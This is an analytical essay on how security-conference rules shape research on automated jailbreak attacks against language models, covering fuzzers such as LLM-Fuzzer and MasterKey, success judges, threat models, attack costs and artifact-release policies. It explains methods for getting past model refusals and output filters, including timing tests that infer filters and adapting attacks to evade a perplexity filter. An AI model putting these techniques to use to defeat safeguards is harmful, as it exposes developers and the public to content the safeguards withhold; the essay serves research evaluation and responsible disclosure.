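# How security-conference rules shape research on language-model jailbreaks

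## Jailbreak fuzzing and how security conferences review it

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read text and write text in reply. Their developers train them to refuse requests for malware, hate speech and much else. People first found jailbreaks by hand and shared them online. Since 2024, the leading computer-security conferences have also published papers on programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Chinese software-security groups and their collaborators abroad developed many of these programs.

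There are four such conferences: the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Like journals in other fields, computer science conferences have experts review complete papers and publish the accepted ones in their proceedings. Each of the four also has rules for papers about attacks, covering the attacker a paper assumes, the code and data behind its results, research ethics, and researchers' obligations to the developer of a product in which they find a flaw. These rules developed around ordinary software. It is hard to judge whether they have led to better testing or disclosure in jailbreak research without knowing how the attacks work and what a paper goes through before publication.

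### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is a way of testing software that Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, trace to work that Miller and others published in 1990. The tester starts with a few inputs, known as seeds, picks one, changes it a little, runs the program on the result and watches what happens. The tester repeats this many thousands of times, looking for crashes, which usually indicate bugs.

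But crashes are rare, so a fuzzer guided only by crashes would get little feedback. Modern fuzzers therefore also measure progress by code coverage, meaning which parts of the program an input causes to run. If a changed input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new seed even if it did not cause a crash.

Jailbreak fuzzing uses this loop. The seeds are jailbreaks that people wrote. A second language model varies the wording, and the program sends the result to the target together with a harmful test question. If the target answers the question, the new wording goes back into the pool. The search stops when it reaches its query limit. The argument for automating this is that handwritten jailbreaks stop working as models change. Yu and colleagues give the example of a prompt that worked on one version of GPT-3.5 and failed on the next, so someone would have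 had to write another.

LLM-Fuzzer lacks two parts of ordinary fuzzing, crashes and a measure of code coverage. A language model does not crash when it gives a forbidden answer; it writes a fluent paragraph, much as it does when it gives a permitted one. LLM-Fuzzer also treats the target as a system that the tester does not control and can observe only through its replies, so the search has no equivalent of reaching new code and is guided only by completed answers. Yu and colleagues' slides for the 2024 conference list a coverage-guided version as future work.

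This kind of attack is called a black-box attack because it only sends inputs to a model and reads its outputs. It needs no more access than an ordinary customer has, so researchers can run it against commercial chatbots as well as models they have downloaded. It uses up queries, which Yu and colleagues capped at 500 per harmful question in their first experiment.

Jailbreaks don't cause a crash that a fuzzer can detect, so fuzzing for them requires a judge, a person or classifier that decides whether an answer is a successful jailbreak (fuzzing papers call it an oracle). Yu and colleagues reviewed the options, all of which have drawbacks. Human readers judge well but are far too slow for a loop that produces thousands of answers. Restricting the test to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions makes scoring easy but narrows the test. Searching the answer for stock phrases of refusal is simple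 but inaccurate. Asking a strong model such as GPT-4 to judge costs money and runs into query limits.

The researchers chose to train their own small classifier. Four of them spent about three days labelling 7,700 ChatGPT answers as harmful or harmless, settling doubtful cases by vote. They trained the classifier on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest, keeping all answers to the same question in the same set. Its labels matched the human ones 96.16% of the time.

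That is a good figure, but it doesn't establish how reliable the judge is inside the fuzzing loop. The labelled answers all came from ChatGPT, whereas the fuzzer also attacked Llama 2, Meta's downloadable model, whose answers may read differently. The fuzzer also keeps only answers that the judge marks as successful. If the judge wrongly accepts a certain kind of answer, such as one that sounds compliant but contains nothing useful, the search will tend to drift towards such answers, and the error rate among those kept can end up well above the 4% measured on a fixed test set. Software fuzzing is much less exposed to this problem because anyone can rerun the input and see whether the program crashes, while checking a jailbreak requires somebody to read the answer.

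In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful if the chatbot tried to answer the forbidden question, and did not check whether the answer was correct. By that standard, instructions that would never work count as a success. The standard is defensible for testing whether a chatbot follows its own policy, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do.

*MasterKey* also shows that a jailbreak can target more than the model. It defines jailbreaking as getting past the measures a service provider uses to enforce its usage policy. It infers from the response times of Bing Chat and Google's Bard that both services probably scanned answers for forbidden content while the model was still writing them, though it calls this reconstruction an approximation. If the reconstruction is roughly right, a prompt that beats the model alone may still fail against the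 product built around it, and results on a downloaded model don't carry over to a commercial chatbot without a separate test.

Results also vary by chance, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. The same input can succeed on one try and fail on the next. To account for this, Deng and colleagues ran a preliminary study that tested every pairing of question and prompt ten times on each of four chatbots, for a total of 68,000 queries, and reviewed the results by hand.

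### From call for papers to proceedings

A conference opens each round with a call for papers, which sets the deadlines, topics and rules. The rules change from year to year, so anyone attributing an effect to them has to check which rules applied when. USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, introduced a new open-science policy and new ethics guidelines for the 2025 edition. Jailbreak papers published in 2024 were reviewed before either applied, so the 2025 guidelines can't explain an exemplary ethics statement in one of them.

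The recent calls for papers, for the 2027 editions of three of the conferences and the 2026 edition of CCS, describe much the same process. Authors register a title and abstract about a week before they submit the paper. The program chairs, who run the review, can then desk-reject a paper, which means turning it down before any reviewer has read it. They can do this because of broken formatting or an author's name in a submission that should be anonymous, but for a paper on language models the more likely reason is that they decide it belongs elsewhere.

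The conferences draw that line in different places. USENIX names jailbreaks among the attacks it considers relevant, provided the work matters to people who study the security of whole systems, and it desk-rejects papers outside its scope. The NDSS Symposium has a sub-committee for "Topic Concerns", which may reject without review any paper whose main contribution is in AI or machine learning. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* has a separate track for the security of machine learning and rules out papers that present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes". A list of clever prompts could easily fail that test. A fuzzer has a better chance because it is a method with a stated search procedure and budget, which other researchers could run on models released after the paper. To that extent, the scope rules favour automated attacks over handmade ones before reviewers consider quality.

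The remaining papers go to the program committee, a large panel of researchers who review them without knowing who wrote them. The committee gives the weakest papers an early rejection after the first reviews, and the rest go on to further review. In the first cycle for 2027, USENIX took papers until August 25, 2026, set early rejections for October 6 and planned to send decisions on December 3, 100 days after the submission deadline.

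Between the later reviews and the decision, authors can respond in a rebuttal. At CCS this lasted three or four days in 2026. NDSS adds about a week of discussion with the reviewers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy assigns each paper one of two kinds of rebuttal, only one of which lets authors add new material, and only if the reviewers asked for it. Authors who break these terms get an immediate rejection. For a jailbreak paper, the rebuttal is a natural time for reviewers to ask for a run on a newer model or a check of the judge against human readers. How much of this authors can do depends on the venue's rules and the time it allows.

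The four conferences differ more in their verdicts than in how they review. USENIX Security can accept a paper outright or accept it subject to a shepherd, a reviewer who makes sure the authors make the changes the committee wants. CCS and NDSS can ask for a minor revision, such as a small extra experiment, and NDSS can also ask for a major one, with new experiments and a second review. The IEEE symposium has no conditional acceptance. Its reviewers judge the paper as submitted, plus whatever they requested in the rebuttal, and every accepted paper appears with a short public statement of why the committee accepted it and what concerns remained. A shepherd removes a concern from the statement once the authors have addressed it. The statement gives outsiders some record of a paper's known weaknesses, which the other three conferences do not promise in their calls for papers.

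Reviewers at the NDSS Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can also send a paper to an ethics committee. After a paper is accepted, a separate committee can evaluate its artifacts, meaning its code and data. USENIX Security made an availability check compulsory for papers accepted to its 2026 conference, while artifact evaluation is optional at the IEEE symposium, NDSS and CCS.

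Publication is the last step, and it can happen before the conference. USENIX posts first-cycle papers online once it has the final versions, months before the meeting, unless the authors ask for an embargo. The IEEE symposium publishes accepted papers as soon as it receives the final copies.

By then a jailbreak paper may have been public for most of a year. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, a version of the paper put online before review is complete, and give talks about it. The IEEE symposium allows preprints but asks authors not to advertise them widely. The NDSS Symposium neither encourages nor forbids them, and the CCS call has no rule on them. For most research, the concern is that a preprint may let reviewers guess who wrote the paper. A jailbreak preprint can also publish the whole attack, since the attack is a piece of text. A conference can still reject the paper or ask for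 a more careful release, but it cannot take back what is already online.

### Why Chinese groups submit to these conferences

Part of the answer is the ranking published by the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's professional society for computing. It sorts the world's computer-science journals and conferences into classes A, B and C, and universities base their own requirements on it. Beijing Jiaotong University (2025) puts all four security conferences in the top class of its cybersecurity list, alongside the main cryptography meetings, and defines that class by CCF's class A. A deadline list from China University of Petroleum (East China) (2025) also puts NDSS in class A.

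These lists also affect individual students. Tsinghua University (2019) made its own ranking to show computing students what research output it expects, and it encourages them to try class A venues first. Zhejiang University (2026) includes CCS, NDSS and USENIX Security among the conferences it recognises for undergraduates. A doctoral student who has developed an automated jailbreak attack and needs to meet a graduation requirement has a clear reason to submit it to a highly ranked conference.

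The top of the list is also fairly stable. CCF's 2015 revision took a year and involved nominations, then expert review, then a secret ballot, and every venue already in class A stayed there. A research group could plan several years of work around such a ranking with little worry that it would change.

The ranking explains why researchers favour prestigious venues, but not why these papers went to security conferences in particular. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's list of CCF-recommended conferences puts ACL, the main language-processing conference, in class A, along with ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences. A jailbreak paper at any of the three would earn the same rank.

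The methods may explain why these researchers chose security conferences. Yu and colleagues present their work as an extension of software fuzzing and compare their design with AFL, a widely used fuzzer for ordinary programs. Deng and colleagues took the idea of timing a chatbot's replies from an old attack on web databases, in which the attacker learns about a hidden system from how long it takes to respond. Reviewers at a security conference know these techniques and can quickly see what is new in applying them to chatbots. USENIX Security also lists fuzzing as a topic of its own. This explanation is an inference from the papers' contents, and the choice could depend as much on where a supervisor has published before or which deadline came next.

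"Chinese groups" is also a loose label. *LLM-Fuzzer* came from Northwestern University in the United States and Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company where the first author did part of the work as an intern. *MasterKey* came from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the University of New South Wales, Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and Virginia Tech. CCF's ranking directly affects the careers of some of these researchers but has little effect on others.

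### The sampled papers

The sample of jailbreak research from security conferences contains seven papers. The 2024 USENIX programme lists *LLM-Fuzzer*, *Don't Listen To Me* and *Making Them Ask and Answer* together, and *MasterKey* is in the 2024 NDSS proceedings. For *Papillon*, *JailFuzzer* and *Do Anything Now*, the table gives the venue that other researchers usually cite.

| Paper | Kind of work | Target systems | Venue |
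|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu and colleagues) | Fuzzer | Language models, chiefly Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo | USENIX Security 2024 |
| *Papillon* | Fuzzer | Language models | Usually cited as USENIX Security 2025 |
| *JailFuzzer* | Fuzzer | Image generators | Usually cited as IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2025 |
| *MasterKey* (Deng and colleagues) | Other automated attack | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Bing Chat, Ernie | NDSS 2024 |
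| *Making Them Ask and Answer* | Other automated attack | Language models | USENIX Security 2024 |
| *Don't Listen To Me* | Study of jailbreak prompts | Language models | USENIX Security 2024 |
| *Do Anything Now* | Measurement study | Language models | Usually cited as CCS 2024 |

Only *LLM-Fuzzer*, *Papillon* and *JailFuzzer* are fuzzers in the strict sense, with a pool of inputs that the program varies, runs, judges and feeds back. *MasterKey* trains a language model to write jailbreaks. *Making Them Ask and Answer* disguises a harmful request and gets the target model to reconstruct it, and its main claimed advantage is that this takes few queries. *Don't Listen To Me* and *Do Anything Now* mainly study how, and how well, jailbreaks that people had already written work. A rule that suits one kind of paper may fit another badly. For instance, a measurement study may have no new attack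 to report to a developer, although it can still show that an old one works.

Another reason to treat *JailFuzzer* separately is that its targets generate images. A successful attack produces an image that the system should have withheld, and *JailFuzzer*'s judge evaluates images, whereas the other fuzzers' judges evaluate text. Success rates from *JailFuzzer* and *LLM-Fuzzer* therefore measure different things, even though both use the same fuzzing loop.

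## Threat models: which attackers the papers assume

A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, and what they want. Without one, it is hard to judge how much a successful attack matters. A funded research group can run a search that takes 50,000 queries, but someone with a free chatbot account cannot. A prompt that works only on a downloaded model does not help an attacker who is targeting a commercial service.

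### The USENIX rule

USENIX asks authors who submit machine-learning papers to its 2027 symposium to provide a threat model that covers the attackers considered, the threat surfaces (the parts of the system open to attack, which may include more than the model), and the attack's generality and practicality. Its instructions do not define the last two terms. Generality seems to mean the range of models and questions on which the attack works, and practicality whether someone could carry it out with a manageable amount of resources, but a reviewer could reasonably read them differently.

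Under the rules on the same page, jailbreak research is in scope only if it matters to systems researchers. A paper on robustness must involve an adversary who deliberately tries to affect the system, so a study of how noisy data affects a model does not qualify.

Authors also have to choose a field for their paper, and jailbreak fuzzers are a slightly odd case. When a paper uses machine learning to solve a security problem, USENIX wants it filed under that problem, so a paper on using a language model to find bugs in ordinary software belongs under software security. A jailbreak fuzzer takes its method from software security, but its target is a model, so it fits better under the security of machine learning. USENIX gives a benchmark of prompt injection attacks as an example of work in that field.

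The wording is recent. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024), for the 2025 conference, lists "Security of AI" as a topic with no special instructions. Its general scope rule already allowed the conference to reject a paper without full review if the paper had no clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. In the next edition, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), the topic list refers authors to a separate section on machine learning "to prevent desk rejection". That section contains the four-part request in almost the same words as the 2027 page, which adds that the list of example attacks is not exhaustive.

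Under the 2026 call, authors "should" provide a threat model, but this is not among the things that papers "MUST" do. The chairs desk-reject papers that break any of those requirements, which include adding appendices on ethics and open science, keeping the authors anonymous, and not squeezing out white space to fit the page limit. Reviewers decide what to do about a paper that lacks a threat model.

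The scope rules at CCS and NDSS also exclude some machine-learning papers, but a paper can satisfy either rule without describing an attacker. At the IEEE symposium, reviewers who doubt that an attacker is realistic can say so in the public statement that accompanies an accepted paper.

The four-part rule also came too late to explain what the sampled papers contain. Even for the 2025 USENIX conference, the last final versions were due in June 2025, two months before the first submission deadline under the 2026 call. The rule is useful here only as a standard to compare the papers against.

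### What the attack papers state

Of the three sampled papers, *Papillon* (2024) comes closest to what USENIX now wants. Its "Threat Model" section lists what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker can query the target up to some limit and can collect prompts from public forums, for instance to train a judge. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters or the probabilities it assigns to words, and does not know how the developer trained it or which defences are in place. The attacker's goal is an answer that is harmful, correct and relevant.

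Yu and colleagues include no threat model section in *LLM-Fuzzer*, so readers have to infer the attacker from remarks about method. The clearest remark is in the review of related work, where they contrast their black-box approach with attacks that need a model's internal data. Deng and colleagues give no separate threat model in *MasterKey* before reporting their results. They show a "malicious user" in a diagram and then move on to the experiments.

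| Paper | Separate threat-model section | Access | Queries | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu and colleagues) | No | Inputs and replies | At most 500 per question in the first experiment | An answer the judge labels harmful |
| *MasterKey* (Deng and colleagues) | None before the evaluation | Inputs, replies and response times | 272,000 in the main evaluation | An attempt to answer a forbidden question |
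| *Papillon* | Yes | Inputs and replies, no knowledge of defences | A limit, with no number in that section | A correct, relevant and harmful answer |

All three attacks are black-box, but the term covers a good deal of variation. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told users which policy a refused request had broken, while Bing Chat and Bard gave only a general refusal. An attacker with the same formal access therefore learned more from some services than from others. Researchers also apply the label loosely. *Papillon* classes AutoDAN, an attack from a machine-learning venue, as black-box in its comparison table but calls it grey-box a few pages later because the attack needs the model's word probabilities.

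The attackers also differ in what they know about defences. *Papillon*'s attacker starts with no knowledge of them. Deng and colleagues' attacker tries to infer them from the timing tests, then designs prompts around the results. Both attackers are plausible, but a defence that holds against the first may not hold against the second.

The query limits have little to do with the constraints on a real attacker. Yu and colleagues' limit of 500 queries is a sensible way to stop an experiment, but they do not derive it from what a service would allow or what an attacker would pay. Deng and colleagues' total comes from the design of their test, which used 85 original prompts, ten rewritten versions of each, 20 questions, four chatbots and four models to do the rewriting. That total measures the effort of comparing methods, and an attacker who wanted one answer would need far fewer queries.

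The four-part rule fits *Do Anything Now* and *Don't Listen To Me* less well because they study existing jailbreaks. Such a study partly has to find out who the attackers are, and a threat model written in advance could even hinder that.

### The template applied to LLM-Fuzzer

*LLM-Fuzzer* is a good test of the rule because Yu and colleagues report most of the information it requires, even though they were not trying to follow it.

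Yu and colleagues intend their method for red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. They describe the harms they fear, such as misinformation and offensive content produced in bulk, but not who would cause them. Their method implies that an attacker needs an account with programming access, a collection of handwritten jailbreaks (the researchers used 77 from earlier work), a second language model to reword them, and a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. Someone with moderate programming skill could assemble these. So could the developer's own staff, who would not risk having their account closed.

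The attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo target the model OpenAI sold to developers through its API, which may not behave like the ChatGPT product. For Llama 2, the black-box restriction is voluntary, since anyone who has downloaded the model can inspect its parameters or retrain it. A real attacker might do that instead of using a fuzzer.

The first experiment used 100 harmful questions, chosen because none of the 77 handwritten jailbreaks could get either target to answer them. This made the test demanding, since the program could not succeed simply by reusing prompts that already worked. Yu and colleagues also developed prompts on three models and tried them on twelve others, with 100 new questions. The prompts did worst on Google's Gemini. The evidence for generality is therefore fairly broad across the models of that period, but it is uneven and does not cover later ones.

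A successful search against GPT-3.5 Turbo (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) took about 225 queries on average and used about 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers charge. Yu and colleagues put the cost at $0.048 per question. At the same price per query, a failed search that reached the 500-query limit would have cost about $0.11.

The token count looks low, at 284 tokens per query for prompt and answer together. *Papillon* gives an average length of 534 tokens for GPTFuzzer, an earlier version of the same program, when it attacked GPT-4. The count may leave out some calls, such as those to the model that rewords the prompts. But the search was still cheap, because even ten times the cost would be under a dollar.

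The $0.048 figure for GPT-3.5 does not carry over to other models. In the *Papillon* comparison, running GPTFuzzer against GPT-4 on ten questions cost about $22.55 and succeeded on 30% of them. If that sum covers all ten questions, each answered question cost about $7.50, roughly 150 times the GPT-3.5 figure. GPT-4 cost more per token and was harder to jailbreak. Whether an attack is "practical" therefore depends on the model and its price, so the $0.048 figure is meaningful only when the model is named.

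The price also does not include the hand-labelling that went into the judge. A later attacker could avoid that labelling by reusing a published judge or by reading the replies, though a red team testing hundreds of questions on every new model could not sensibly read every reply.

*LLM-Fuzzer* also assumes more than one attacker. In the first experiment, the program looks for an answer to a single question. In the second, it has 50,000 queries to find prompts that work on many questions, which would cost about $11 at the first experiment's price per query. In the third, it spends 150,000 queries on three models and then tries the best prompts on other models, using either one or five per question. This last attacker does a great deal of work in advance and almost none on the final target. A single sentence on practicality would have to pick one of these attackers or describe each of them.

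### Bans, filters and useful answers

Even a completed template can omit obstacles that determine whether an attack works outside a laboratory, such as account bans. Deng and colleagues left Ernie, the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot, out of their preliminary study partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension. They later tested it with only 20 prompts and 20 questions, citing the same risk and a rate limit on queries.

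*LLM-Fuzzer* stops at its first success, so its average of 225 queries per forbidden question includes more than 200 failures. Repeated failures like these got accounts suspended on Ernie. If a service closed an account after 20 failures, the attacker would need about a dozen accounts per question, and the cost of getting them would matter far more than the five cents spent on tokens. Bans would be much less effective against an attacker who develops prompts elsewhere, because that attacker sends the target only a handful of queries. A claim that an attack is practical would be more useful if it included the number of failed attempts the target's operator sees, as well as the total number of queries.

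Filters around the model are harder to account for, because researchers can seldom see them. Deng and colleagues inferred that Bard and Bing Chat scanned answers while generating them, based on tests that changed the order of two questions in one message. When a harmless question came before a forbidden one, the refusal took about as long as a full answer, which suggested that neither service checked the user's message before answering. When the forbidden question came first, Bard refused after little more than a second, compared with three to ten seconds for ordinary answers.

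Such filters might have mattered a great deal. The handwritten jailbreaks in Deng and colleagues' preliminary study worked about one time in five on GPT-3.5 and less than one time in a hundred on Bard and Bing Chat, although differences between the models could account for part of this gap. However, when Yu and colleagues tried OpenAI's moderation tool as a possible judge, it flagged only about 13% of the answers they had labelled harmful, so a filter built on that tool alone would have let most of them through.

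What an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on the type of content. Hate speech is harmful as text, so the attacker needs only a fluent answer. Instructions have to be correct and offer something the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere. *LLM-Fuzzer*'s judge looks for harmful content and does not check whether instructions would work. *Papillon*'s threat model does require correct answers, but the second judge, which scores each answer, is GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a language model's score is weak evidence that instructions are accurate.

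An attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak if the model already answers the question without one. Deng and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning but that its chatbots answered their test questions on the subject anyway. They restricted their attack to four categories where every provider had a prohibition and enforced it: illegal use, harmful or abusive content, violations of privacy, and adult content. Any account of what a jailbreak achieves should include a simple check of whether the model refuses without it.

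### Two critiques of academic attackers

Complaints that researchers assume unrealistic attackers predate jailbreak fuzzing. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers of machine-learning systems tend to use simple tactics, while researchers concentrate on elaborate algorithms. (Gradients are the internal signals that show how a change to the input would change the model's output.) Apruzzese and colleagues want precise threat models that account for cost.

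The fuzzers fare rather well at first glance, since they compute no gradients and Yu and colleagues report a price. But the deeper complaint, that an attacker may have easier options, still applies. Yu and colleagues chose questions on which handwritten jailbreaks had failed, which is the right way to show that a fuzzer adds something. However, a person whose handwritten jailbreak fails can also try a less guarded model, split the request into innocent-looking parts, or use a search engine. The fuzzer matters to that person only if it is easier than all of these. The USENIX template doesn't require that comparison, and the sampled papers' cost figures don't include it. Without it, a low price doesn't show that attackers are likely to use a fuzzer.

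For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how their organisations used AI, and compared the answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied kinds of attack. All the threat models applied somewhere, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more information than was usually available in practice. The survey covered older attacks such as data poisoning and model stealing, so it applies to jailbreaks only by analogy.

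By this analogy, the access that the sampled attacks assume looks realistic, since any customer can send text to a chatbot. The attacks look less realistic in another respect. Grosse and colleagues point out that researchers study models in isolation, while companies use them as parts of larger systems. *MasterKey* partly addresses this by attacking finished chatbots, but *LLM-Fuzzer* mostly does not. The USENIX request for threat surfaces could help here if reviewers do not accept "the model" as a complete answer.

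### A threat model that can be measured

These threat models are all described in words, which makes them hard to compare. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical limit on the attacker in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML. Under this limit, a jailbreak counts only if its text is not too unnatural. They also report how many arithmetic operations each attack used, a measure of computation that does not depend on the hardware, but their formal definition does not limit this number.

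They measure unnaturalness with pairs of neighbouring tokens. From a collection of about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, they counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of token *b* after token *a* is then

P(b | a) = count(a, b) / count(a),

with a small adjustment so that pairs missing from the collection do not get a probability of zero. A run of eight tokens contains seven such pairs. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/P over the seven, so rare pairs push it up. Boreiko and colleagues set the limit at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. Roughly speaking, an attacker may use odd phrasing, but not a stretch in which the typical pair has less than a 1 in 38,000 chance of occurring.

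Boreiko and colleagues also specify that the attacker sends one message, gets one reply, and cannot remove the provider's safety instructions or write the beginning of the model's answer. The attacker may inspect the model's internals. This assumption is generous, but the researchers want a lower bound on safety, and only one of the five attacks they test uses that access.

How well the limit works depends on what the attacker knows. It worked almost perfectly against the original versions of the two attacks that produce the strangest text. Boreiko and colleagues then rewrote the attacks to respect the limit, and most of the lost success came back. Across ten models, the stronger attack had an average success rate of 89% with no limit and 82% when the limit was in place and the attacker knew about it. These results are a good reason to be wary of *Papillon*'s assumption that the attacker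 knows nothing about defences. The assumption fits many attackers, but a defence that looks strong under it may succeed only because the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

Boreiko and colleagues compared their filter with one that uses the target model's own estimate of how natural a text is. On 50 questions put to a small Llama 2 model, the adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time against both filters but needed about four and a half times as much computation against the second. They think this extra computation gives a false sense of security, since anyone with enough computing power can still exploit the weakness. Under the USENIX template, it would count as a real difference in practicality. I doubt that either view is simply wrong, because the attacker's computing power matters to a company that wants to know who will attack it next month but not to a developer who wants to know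 whether a model is sound.

The limit on unnatural text would do little to separate the fuzzers from one another, because a language model writes their prompts to be fluent and most would probably pass. Counting arithmetic operations doesn't suit an attack on a commercial chatbot either, since the count depends on the size of the model, which providers often keep secret. Papers should instead report the resources the attacker uses, which are queries, tokens and accounts.

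The limit also depends on language. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful questions and ran them through the filter, which had rejected only one of the English originals. It rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 29% of the German ones, but none of the Chinese. An ordinary Finnish sentence could therefore fall outside the threat model while a Chinese jailbreak stayed within it. Groups that test chatbots in several languages, as Deng and colleagues did with Ernie, would have to reset the limit for each language before using it for comparisons.

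## Artifact evaluation and the release of attack material

A precise threat model is of limited use if nobody else can repeat the attack. To check a success rate, outsiders need the paper's artifacts: the code that searched for attack prompts, the prompts it found, the test questions and the judge that scored the answers. An attacker could use most of these files too. The conferences' artifact rules therefore have to address both whether the material works and who should be able to get it.

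### How the check works

For its 2026 conference, USENIX asked authors to provide artifacts before peer review. Authors shared their files through an anonymous link and listed them in an "Open Science" appendix of up to one page. Reviewers could then look at the code while deciding whether to believe the results.

After the program committee conditionally accepted a paper, a separate artifact evaluation committee took over. In the first cycle, most authors got their decision on December 4, 2025, and had until December 11 to resubmit their artifacts under their own names on a site built for permanent storage. USENIX recommended Zenodo, a public research archive, and did not accept GitHub, where programmers commonly share code, presumably because owners can change or delete what they put there. The committee checked that everything the authors had promised was public, matched what the reviewers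 had seen, and covered the paper's main contributions. A paper had to pass this check to stay in the conference, and it then carried an "Artifacts Available" badge.

This availability check was compulsory, but it did not require anyone to reproduce a result. Reproduction was part of an optional second stage, which opened after the final papers were due. Authors could ask for a "functional" badge, a "reproduced" badge or both. They wrote an artifact appendix that matched each of the paper's main claims to an experiment. At least two committee members worked through the appendix and had about four weeks to sort out problems with the authors.

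The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026 calls an artifact "available" if anyone can retrieve it, permanently. "Functional" means that it does what the paper leads a reader to expect and runs on machines other than the authors'. "Reproduced" means that the committee used it to obtain the paper's main results. The committee's numbers may differ from the paper's within an agreed tolerance, provided they support the same claims.

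None of these badges certifies that an experiment measures the right thing. A jailbreak fuzzer with a lenient judge could earn all three, because the committee would run the same judge and get the same inflated success rate.

A missing badge is also easy to misread, because authors choose which badges to request. On secartifacts, a website that records artifact evaluations at security conferences, *Results* lists 56 available, 46 functional and 37 reproduced badges for the 2026 IEEE symposium. The difference of 19 between available and reproduced badges may include papers whose authors never requested the reproduced badge. For another round, with 63 artifacts, secartifacts' *Results* reports 45 reproduced badges, or 90% of those requested. That implies about 50 requests and five failures, so about 13 of the 18 artifacts without the badge were never submitted for it.

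### From voluntary badges to the 2027 rule

When *LLM-Fuzzer* and *Don't Listen To Me* appeared at USENIX Security in 2024, artifact evaluation was voluntary. For the 2025 conference, USENIX told authors to make their results publicly available or explain why they could not, and it made the availability check compulsory for every accepted paper. The main change in 2026 was that authors had to provide artifacts at submission, when reviewers could still act on what they found.

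Under USENIX's *Ethics and open science policy*, a paper faces immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance, if its authors do not share their artifacts publicly and permanently. The 2026 rules let authors withhold material because of a licence, a confidentiality agreement or an ethical concern, provided they justified this at submission and the reviewers agreed. The exception covered only the sensitive part, so authors with a dangerous dataset still had to publish their ordinary code. USENIX recommended putting the dataset in an archive that releases files only to people the authors approve. Authors who restricted anything that was not sensitive could lose their acceptance.

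The exception for attack material has since broadened. In its 2026 call, USENIX let authors hold back methods that others might misuse "before defenses are deployed". The 2027 call simply lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for holding material back.

The older wording suits ordinary software, where a flaw is usually patched by a certain date. A reviewer could reasonably ask when the danger would end and expect publication after that. Jailbreaks seldom have such a date. A developer may train the next version of a chatbot to refuse a particular prompt, but copies of an older model that people have already downloaded stay the same. The 2027 wording fits jailbreaks better, but it also lets authors withhold prompts indefinitely without naming any event that would lead them to publish.

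Under its new rules, USENIX asks authors to give reviewers even artifacts they don't plan to publish, if at all possible, and binds the reviewers to confidentiality. A reviewer could then try an unpublished jailbreak before voting on the paper. Authors have three days after the paper deadline to prepare the files and can't change them during review.

USENIX has also discouraged later checking by dropping replication papers, which repeat earlier studies. It invited them for 2026 but will not accept them for 2027. Rerunning a 2024 fuzzer on newer models would be an obvious replication study, but a paper that does this will now need a further contribution to fit the call, or another venue.

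### The other three conferences

ACM CCS's 2026 rules are the closest to those at USENIX. CCS requires an Open Science appendix and gives authors three days after the submission deadline to upload artifacts. It accepts the risk of releasing an attack too early as a reason to withhold material, and encourages authors to provide partial, synthetic or redacted versions instead. For a jailbreak fuzzer, the obvious redaction is to share the program and withhold the prompts it found. Reviewers may reject a paper if they cannot assess a central contribution without the missing files and are not convinced by the explanation for withholding them.

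At ACM CCS, the tests of whether an artifact works and whether its results can be reproduced are optional. According to the conference's 2025 *Call for Artifacts*, the evaluation process was in place in the two preceding years, so it already existed when *Do Anything Now* appeared in 2024.

NDSS gives authors more choice. Evaluation was voluntary for 2026, and NDSS's *Artifact Evaluation* keeps it optional for 2027. The 2026 *Call for Artifacts* let authors take part without releasing their files to the public. The committee could therefore confirm that a set of jailbreaks worked, while later readers without the files would have to rely on its finding.

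The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also lets authors submit confidential files, but expects them to publish a meaningful part afterwards. It may refuse the badges if the public version contains much less than the evaluated one and no longer makes sense by itself. A fuzzer released without the prompts it discovered would probably be acceptable, because the program is useful alone, but a paper whose only artifact is a collection of jailbreaks could not expect the same treatment if its authors withheld the collection.

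These differences matter more for jailbreaks than the number of badges offered. All four conferences give a committee some way to examine an attack, but they differ on what outsiders should be able to examine later.

### What the sampled papers released

Two of the sampled papers study jailbreaks that people had already written, and their main artifacts are collections of those prompts. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *In-The-Wild Jailbreak Prompts on LLMs*, the public repository for *Do Anything Now*, describe 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, of which they count 1,405 as jailbreaks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, published 448 jailbreaks and 161 harmful questions. (Their first author, Zhiyuan Yu, is not the Jiahao Yu who led *LLM-Fuzzer*.)

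The fuzzers also have programs to release. *Papillon*'s developers promised in their abstract to publish their code with the paper. The fourth version of its public artifact is dated January 24, 2025, more than six months before the conference.

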